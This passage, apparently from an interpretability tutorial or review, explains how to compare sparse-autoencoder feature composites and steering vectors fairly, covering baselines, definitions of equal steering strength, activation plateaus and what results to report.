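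Whitening can shrink the gap between groups of texts that differ in the concept being studied. Suppose half the texts are formal and half casual, and the group means are 6 apart along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The total variance along that direction is 1 + 9 = 10, so whitening the activations divides the gap by √10, from 6 to 1.9. Using the covariance within each group avoids this but requires labels. The discriminant analysis that Li and colleagues applied to word pairs relies on the same idea.

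Directions in which activations hardly vary cause the opposite problem. Whitening stretches them, so if a steering direction has a small error along one of them, that error can dominate the cosine. Estimating the covariance of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream also takes many more than 4,096 texts. With fewer than 4,096, some directions appear to have no variance, and the covariance matrix has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a small constant to every variance, but the result then depends on the constant.

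Some SAEs work in rescaled coordinates. For example, O'Neill and colleagues normalised their embeddings to zero mean and unit variance before training. If such scaling treats each coordinate separately, converting the directions back to the original units will change the cosines between composites.

### Random feature sets as a baseline

A third option is to leave the composites unchanged and compare their cosine with the values expected by chance. These come from drawing two random sets of features from the same dictionary, with the same sizes, weights and signs as the real composites, and computing the cosine between their sums. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how unusual the observed value is. At $r$ = 0.05, random sums of 100 features have an average cosine of about 0.84, so an observed cosine of 0.86 is unremarkable. The same value would be striking for sums of 10 features, because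 random sums of that size average 0.34.

Random vectors are a poor substitute for random features as a baseline. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about ±0.016, and so is the cosine between two sums of 100 random directions each. By comparison, a cosine of 0.84 between two sums of features would look like overwhelming evidence of similarity, even though unrelated features would produce it.

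The random sets should also share as many features as the sets being compared. At $r$ = 0.05, two sums of ten features each have an expected cosine of 0.54 if they share three features, compared with 0.34 if they share none.

Deciding how closely to match the sets in other respects is harder. Zhang and Wang found that near-duplicate directions, with cosines of at least 0.7, are concentrated among dominant features. In the median SAE, a feature in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature. If the composites consist of strongly active features, random sets from the whole dictionary will probably have too little overlap, so it makes sense to match features on dominance.

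Matching the random sets on topic changes what the comparison tests. In the made-up dictionary, two sums of code features have a cosine of 0.92. Random sets average about 0.86 when drawn from the whole dictionary and 0.92 when drawn only from code features, so the two sums resemble each other more than arbitrary sets do, but no more than random sets of code features do on average. The topic-matched baseline is right when the concept of interest is narrower than code, such as error handling, but when the concept is code itself, this baseline removes the similarity that the comparison should detect.

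This remedy is the safest default of the three because it cannot distort the composites. The other two are better for particular purposes, such as removing a known nuisance direction or comparing detectors whose scores have very different spreads.

### From cosine to meaning

A cosine well above the baseline is only moderate evidence of similar meaning. Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of 0.42 between decoder cosines and the similarity of the features' written explanations.

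They also describe two features in an SAE for Pythia-160M that mostly fire on different tokens, although their directions have a cosine of 0.74. One responds to "the" and the other to possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired on the same token only 7 times. Adding either direction where neither feature was active changed the model's output in almost the same way, with a cosine of 0.94 between the effects. Composites with a high cosine can therefore have similar steering effects even when their members detect different things.

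Two directions can also represent the same concept despite a fairly low cosine. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on the image and text embeddings of CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in one space. They matched features by how strongly they activated on the same image–caption pairs. The image and text features for baseball had a cosine of only 0.58, and those for policeman 0.50. Lee and colleagues connect this to a known offset between image and text embeddings. The same can happen with composites from different kinds of input, so it helps to check whether their scores rise and fall together on matched examples before concluding that they differ.

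## Comparing steering effects at equal strength

Cosines and projection scores can't show which of two composites steers a model better. That requires steering with both at equal strength, and "equal strength" can mean four different things.

| What is equal | How to set it | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | Each member gets the same $c$ as a feature steered alone | Composites with many members, because their total push is longer |
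| Total length | $c\|v\|$ is the same for both directions | Composites whose members all contribute to the effect |
| Geometry | The activation's norm and angle change by the same amount | Directions that point partly along the activation, because they need a longer push to turn it equally far |
| Damage | Both directions make the model equally worse at something unrelated | Directions with few side effects, or with side effects that the damage measure misses |

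### Coefficient and total length

Suppose three perpendicular unit directions have effects that add. We compare the first direction alone with the sum of all three.

| | First direction | Sum, same coefficient | Sum, same total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the push | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Push along each member | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Effect if every member contributes 1 per unit | 1 | 3 | 1.73 |
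| Effect if only the first member contributes | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |

When a composite of $k$ perpendicular, equally weighted members is scaled to the same length as a single member, each member is added at only $1/\sqrt{k}$ of that length, which is 0.32 for ten members and 0.1 for a hundred. The composite has $\sqrt{k}$ times the effect of one member if all of them contribute equally, but if only one contributes, it has $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the effect of that member alone.

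With equal coefficients, adding a useless feature doesn't weaken the others, so adding features can seem to have no downside. Equal coefficients are appropriate for testing the effect of adding feature B to a model already steered with feature A. Claiming that a composite is a better direction than a single feature requires, at minimum, comparing them at equal total length.

### Norm and angle

Pushes of equal length can still change an activation by different amounts. If the activation has norm $a$, the push has length $s$, and the cosine between them is $\gamma$, then

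$$\text{new norm} = \sqrt{a^2 + s^2 + 2as\gamma} \qquad \cos(\text{angle turned}) = \frac{a + s\gamma}{\text{new norm}}$$

For an activation of norm 100 and a push of length 50:

| Cosine between push and activation | New norm | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 86.6 | 30.0° |
| 0 | 111.8 | 26.6° |
| 0.5 | 132.3 | 19.1° |

A sum can also amplify a small tilt that its members share. Suppose 100 features each had a cosine of −0.07 with the mean activation, the strongest typical tilt that Zhang and Wang found, and were perpendicular to each other apart from that shared component. Their sum would have a cosine of −0.57 with the mean activation. Adding the sum would shorten the activation, while adding any one member, scaled to the same length, would lengthen it.

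To keep the norm fixed, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotate the activation instead of adding to it:

$$x(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\, x + \sin(\alpha)\, \|x\|\, \frac{v_\perp}{\|v_\perp\|}$$

Here $v_\perp$ is the part of $v$ perpendicular to the activation $x$. Every direction then turns the activation by exactly the angle $\alpha$. However, this no longer tests ordinary steering, which also changes the activation's norm.

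Norm and angle are worth reporting separately because they affect models differently. In Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that small changes in angle increased the language-modelling loss up to 42.9 times as much as changes in magnitude did. Changes in magnitude, however, did more harm to subject–verb agreement. Other architectures behaved differently, so the pattern may not generalize.

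### Equal damage

Conmy and Nanda compared steering vectors at strengths that damaged the model equally, as measured by its loss on ordinary text. This is often the most useful comparison, since users care how strong an effect they can get before the model becomes unusable. But the comparison depends heavily on how damage is measured.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show how far two measures can disagree. One is a standard detector for broken text, which flags words repeated six times in a row, long runs of one character and very short outputs. The other is lexical diversity, the ratio of different words to total words, relative to unsteered text on the same prompts. For the sum of three features on Qwen3-1.7B, they report:

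| Coefficient | Flagged as broken | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 30.6% | 0.95 |
| +500 | 0% | 0.35 |

The detector misses text that repeats the same phrases. Scoring the steered text by how predictable it is to the unsteered model doesn't catch this repetition, because repeated phrases are highly predictable. In tests, this score accepted repetitive text and rejected a real change of style. Conmy and Nanda's measure avoids the problem by using ordinary text that the steered model didn't write.

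### One feature against a sum of three

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen built what they call a steering grid, which crosses three kinds of direction (a single feature, a sum of features and a random direction) with a range of coefficients. Their three Qwen features were labelled as philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder about the cosmos. All three fired more when the model answered questions like "What's a question that fascinates you?" than when it wrote instructions. They tested steering on three such questions and three practical tasks: a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre.

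Subtracting any one feature at $c$ = −500 left the answers to the practical tasks intact, but subtracting all three at the same coefficient ruined them. Recipes kept their layout but contained invented codes such as "Vc. 100+", and the engine explanation kept repeating "high-pressure".

At −500, the sum's total push was about 955. Because the features overlap slightly, this moved the activation by about 609, 546 and 673 along the three features' directions. A single feature at −1,000 gives a similar total push, but along only one direction. The researchers also steered with 50 random unit directions at −1,000 and counted how many outputs contained placeholder text like the invented codes.

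| Direction | Coefficient | Norm, relative to unsteered | Cosine with unsteered | Placeholder text | Flagged as broken | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy feature | −1,000 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Sum of three | −500 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Random | −1,000 | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |

The sum produced placeholders in 9.7% of outputs, compared with 0.25% for random directions, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the placeholders. The evidence that the sum differs from the single feature is weaker, because their 95% intervals overlap (4.8–18.7% and 0.2–6.0%). Differences are also much smaller on the general measures of damage than on the placeholder count. That count may favour the sum, since one of the detector's two patterns matches the "Vc. 100+" codes that the sum produced.

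Five other sets of three features provided a better control than random directions. These features were active on the practical tasks and unrelated to the introspective questions, and each set's sum had nearly the same length as the original. None of the 360 outputs contained placeholders, but the detector flagged 8% to 54% of each set's outputs as broken. Subtracting three features this strongly can therefore break many outputs whichever features they are, but the placeholders were specific to the original three.

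Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the model can do without any one of these features but needs at least some of them to fill a text with sensible content. The breakdown could also be a reaction to unfamiliar activations. The original features fire mainly on introspective answers, so subtracting them while the model writes a recipe may push the activation to the negative side of their directions instead of removing anything. Setting the three features to zero wherever they are active would help separate the two explanations.

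### How the choice of strength changes the result

The same paper has results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with its own set of three features. Together, they show how much the comparison depends on the definition of equal strength. All figures below are for the three practical tasks.

| Model and effect | Sum of three | One feature, same coefficient | One feature, similar total length |
|---|---|---|---|
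| Qwen, adding: philosophical words appear | 88.9% | 0% | 55.6% |
| Gemma, adding: text breaks down | 58.3% | 0% | 38.9% |
| Llama, subtracting: text breaks down | 20.8% | 0% | 12.5% |

At similar total length, a single feature produces the same effect as the sum, but less often. At equal coefficients, only the sum seems to produce it. The steering vector for the single Gemma feature was somewhat longer than the sum's (400 against 345), so that row may understate the gap at similar length. On Llama, the gap could easily be due to chance, and the two conditions reduced lexical diversity about equally, to 0.30 for the sum and 0.27 for the single feature.

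Some of the sum's advantage remains. On Qwen, the intervals for 88.9% and 55.6% don't overlap. When the researchers added the Llama directions instead of subtracting them, diversity fell to 0.42 with the sum but only to 0.79 with a single feature at the same total length. However, they tested only one member of each set in these comparisons, and another might have matched the sum.

Six prompts are too few to show how general these results are. Of the seven outputs with placeholders, four came from the recipe prompt and two from the tyre prompt, and both tasks have a rigid format that makes missing content easy to spot. Among recipe outputs alone, the sum still produced placeholders more often than random directions did (4 of 12 against 2 of 400), but this only rules out a different mix of prompts in the two conditions as the explanation. The confidence intervals treat every output as independent,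 although outputs for the same prompt resemble each other. Twenty procedural prompts with a few samples each would be more informative than many more samples from the same three.

The Qwen and Gemma SAEs were also a poor match for the models, because they were trained on activations from the base models, before instruction tuning. Only the Llama SAE was trained on activations from the tuned model. The Llama results support a difference between features and random directions, which left almost all of the text intact, but they give the least support to a difference between one feature and three.

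### Effects that change along the coefficient range

Comparing two directions at one coefficient can also mislead because a feature may have a different kind of effect at larger coefficients. In their clearest example, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked Gemma the three introspective questions while steering it with a feature labelled as an AI self-disclaimer.

| Coefficient | −400 | −200 | 0 | +200 | +400 |
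|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers such as "As a large language model" | 2.8% | 61.1% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 55.6% |
| Answers that speak as "we" | 100% | 100% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Lexical diversity | 0.36 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.51 |

At −200, the model writes fluent answers as "we", which you wouldn't expect from the feature's label. At −400, it still says "we", but the text is repetitive. At +200, steering has almost no effect. Testing only −400 or only +200 would therefore miss that steering with this feature can make the model write as "we" without degrading the text.

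The effect was less clean for Qwen's AI self-disclaimer feature. The share of answers with disclaimers fell from 87.5% without steering to 34.4% at +500, where answers became contemplative ("I ponder on the nature of thought"), but only 12 of the 96 answers at that coefficient were free of heavy repetition. Another Qwen feature, for humans creating art, behaved more as hoped. The share of its outputs with philosophical words rose from 0% at −1,000 to 98.6% at +500, then fell slightly at higher coefficients.

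It is unclear how common such changes are. The researchers tested 50 Qwen features with a rule they had fixed in advance, and the only feature it flagged turned out to be producing repetitive text. This result is weak evidence about other models, because Qwen's text had already mostly lost its variety at the coefficients where its style changed.

In an equal-length comparison, each member of a composite gets a weaker push than it would alone, so it may be at a different point on its own curve. If steering with a feature switches the output to "we" only at −200, a composite that gives that feature −60 may not show the effect, though tripling the coefficient might. Comparing whole curves avoids mistaking the missing effect for a property of the combination.

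### Activation plateaus

Uniformly random directions are a weak control because language models tend to ignore small pushes in most directions. Apollo Research's *Interim research report* (2024) describes the prediction that a small push to a real activation should barely change the output, which gives an activation plateau around it. It also describes the prediction that a push along a feature should leave the plateau sooner than a push in a random direction. The reasoning is that a model that computes with overlapping features has to suppress the interference between them while letting real signals through.

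The Apollo experiments on GPT-2 supported both predictions, but they used the difference between two real activations as a stand-in for a feature. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that moving from one activation toward another also subtracts the starting activation, which has a large effect of its own. They instead used the difference between two activations unrelated to the starting one. If activations are sums of features, this difference is a contrast composite whose features were not deliberately chosen. They expect its negative members to be less meaningful than its positive ones.

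Researchers shifted GPT-2 Small's layer 6 activations by equal lengths in different directions on about 2 million tokens and measured how much the next-token predictions changed. Single SAE features that were inactive on the text had more effect than uniformly random directions. They did not reliably have more effect than random directions that matched the covariance of real activations, and those had about the same effect as differences between real activations. So at equal length, a chosen feature doesn't always change predictions more than the difference between two arbitrary activations. The features' effect depended on the type of SAE and was larger for SAEs that used fewer features per token.

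In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of composites in this line of work. They encoded a real activation, swapped its active features for others and decoded the result, which gives a sum composite with realistic strengths. One version used random features, and another matched how often each feature fires. A "structured" version also reproduced the cosines between the strongest feature and the others. They then moved real activations toward these synthetic ones and recorded where the final layer's activations changed fastest.

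| Target | Distance moved at the fastest change | Share of the way to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 | 52% |
| Structured composite | 21.7 | 56% |
| Composite matched on firing frequency | 24.9 | 57% |
| Composite of random features | 25.7 | 55% |
| Random point with realistic mean and covariance | 26.2 | 65% |

The structured composite looks almost like a real activation when steering strength is measured by distance, while the other two composites look almost random. All three are about equally close to real activations when strength is measured as a share of the way to the target. Giglemiani and colleagues explain that the structured composites lay closer to the starting points, so a push of a given length covered a larger share of the way to them. The comparison therefore depends on how equal strength is defined, which leaves the importance of the cosines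 uncertain. Every direction also has the starting activation subtracted from it, which is the flaw that Lee and Heimersheim identified.

A second test pushed the synthetic activations toward random points. The plateaus around them were less pronounced than those around real activations, even for the structured version. A sum of features with plausible strengths therefore doesn't behave like an activation the model would produce itself.

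### Difference-of-means vectors against single features

Preliminary experiments on three larger models suggest that difference-of-means vectors have far stronger effects than single features. Researchers built vectors for English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell and male to female, using thirty prompts on each side. They rotated activations from Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B toward these vectors at an early layer and measured the change at the second-to-last layer.

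The difference-of-means vectors changed the later activations at much smaller angles than single SAE features did. The SAE features mostly behaved like random directions, which were computed as differences between activations on random web text. It made little difference whether the features were active on the prompt, active on the opposite kind of prompt or chosen at random. Adding the directions instead of rotating toward them gave the same ranking, as did measuring the change in the model's predictions. In Qwen, the share of Mandarin in the output peaked at about 80% at an angle of roughly 20°, close to the angle where the internal response peaked, so the measure seems to track a real steering effect.

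This comparison didn't include a contrast composite, so it doesn't show that SAE features make poor steering vectors in combination. Unlike a single feature, a difference-of-means vector combines many features, gives some of them negative weights and includes whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Moving an English activation from English toward Mandarin also removes some of what makes it English, which may have a large effect by itself.

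The exact formula for a difference of means in terms of features splits the vector into parts. Rotating the same activations by the same angles toward each part would test these explanations separately.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The full composite works as well as the original vector | The dictionary contains the direction, spread over many features |
| The composite behaves like a random direction, but the remainder works | The SAE misses what the model responds to |
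| The positive members alone work as well as the full composite | The negative members add little |
| The negative members alone work as well as the full composite | The effect comes from removing what the starting text contains |

A composite with the same weights on randomly chosen features would be a useful control, since it has the same number of features and the same mix of signs as the original.

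### Pure directions and mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later tested whether models respond more to single directions than to mixtures of two. They made each pair of directions perpendicular, rotated activations toward mixtures in different proportions, and found the angle at which the change in a late layer crossed a threshold. They describe the response to a push $v$ as a function of

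$$\sum_i w_i\, |u_i \cdot v|^p$$

where $w_i$ is the model's sensitivity to direction $u_i$. With $p$ = 2 and equal sensitivities, only the total length of the push matters, so mixing costs nothing. With $p$ above 2, a mixture needs a larger push than a pure direction.

The online version, *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs*, reports an average exponent of 2.42 for difference-of-means vectors and 2.28 for SAE features, with 95% intervals that exclude 2. Random directions and other controls had exponents of 2.03 to 2.05. The result for difference-of-means vectors held in six models, but the result for SAE features comes from 33 of the most active features in a single SAE for Gemma-2-9B.

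With these exponents, composites are at a slight disadvantage. Under the formula, an even mixture of $k$ perpendicular members with equal sensitivities needs $k^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times the total push that one member needs for the same effect.

| Members | Extra push, SAE features | Extra push, difference-of-means vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 6% |
| 10 | 15% | 22% |
| 100 | 33% | 49% |

Only the first row is close to anything they measured, and the other two depend on the formula extending to larger mixtures. Even so, the handicap is small compared with the factor of $\sqrt{k}$ between equal coefficients and equal length.

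The exponent for SAE features is consistent with the finding that they behave like random directions, because it compares mixtures with their own members after adjusting for each member's sensitivity. A feature could need a very large push and still need a smaller one than its mixtures do.

The experiment used only positive proportions, so it contains no contrasts. The absolute value in the formula is valid only if pushing backwards along a direction has the same effect as pushing forwards, which the experiment didn't test. The experiment also made each pair perpendicular, which removed the shared component that contrasts are supposed to cancel.

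### Predicting how much steering a feature needs

Unit-length features can need very different coefficients to produce the same effect. *Look Before You Steer* tests whether the geometry of the dictionary predicts the coefficient each feature needs. For each feature related to refusal, the researchers found the smallest positive coefficient that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts. They compared that coefficient with the feature's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours.

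Features in crowded parts of the dictionary tended to need smaller coefficients. Among features that reached the threshold, the rank correlation between crowding and the coefficient needed was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, −0.29 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation disappeared at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen3-8B, geometry didn't predict which of the features that reached the threshold needed smaller coefficients, and the features that never reached it were in more crowded regions, the reverse of the expected pattern.

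The proposed explanation is that steering along one feature also pushes its neighbours, in proportion to their cosine similarity to it. In the 9B model, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal feature as the neighbours of hard-to-steer ones. If so, a single feature in a crowded region would act a little like a sum composite, so it is worth checking a feature's neighbours before attributing a composite's advantage to combining features.

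The predictions are too rough to replace a coefficient sweep. They rank features but give almost no information about the actual coefficient. Most Gemma-2-2B features at layer 20 needed a coefficient of 2, 3 or 5, so there was little variation to predict. The refusal classifier missed over 40% of refusals, which probably weakened the correlations. The study also covers only refusal and only positive coefficients, and doesn't measure side effects. Crowded features might steer easily but cause damage just as easily, in which case they would have no advantage when compared at equal damage.

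Equal coefficients do not guarantee equal steering strength. The typical activation norm, which scaled the steering, was about 188 at layer 24 of the 2B model and 75 at layer 22. The same coefficients therefore applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24, and the outputs collapsed.

### What to report

Anyone who compares composites by steering should give readers enough information to redo the comparison under another definition of strength.

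- **Weights.** List the members, their signed weights and whether the weights apply to unit directions or to raw decoder vectors.
- **Length.** Give the composite's length before any rescaling, the cosines between its members and the total push $c\|v\|$.
- **Activation norm.** Give the typical norm at the steered layer and say which tokens it covers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report a mean of 1,577 over Qwen's prompt tokens, but about 840 over the tokens the model wrote. A push of 955 is 61% of the first figure and 114% of the second. The measured change in norm and angle belongs here too.
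- **Full coefficient curves.** Plot the intended effect and the damage over the whole usable range, for both signs. Use at least two measures of damage, such as lexical diversity and loss on ordinary text.
- **Controls.** Steer with every member alone, both at its weight in the composite and at the composite's total length. Add composites of unrelated features with the same weights and similar cosines, and random directions that match the covariance of real activations. Report the additivity residual too, where there are enough combinations to estimate it.
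- **Prompts.** Give results for each prompt as well as the average, and compute the uncertainty by resampling prompts instead of individual outputs.
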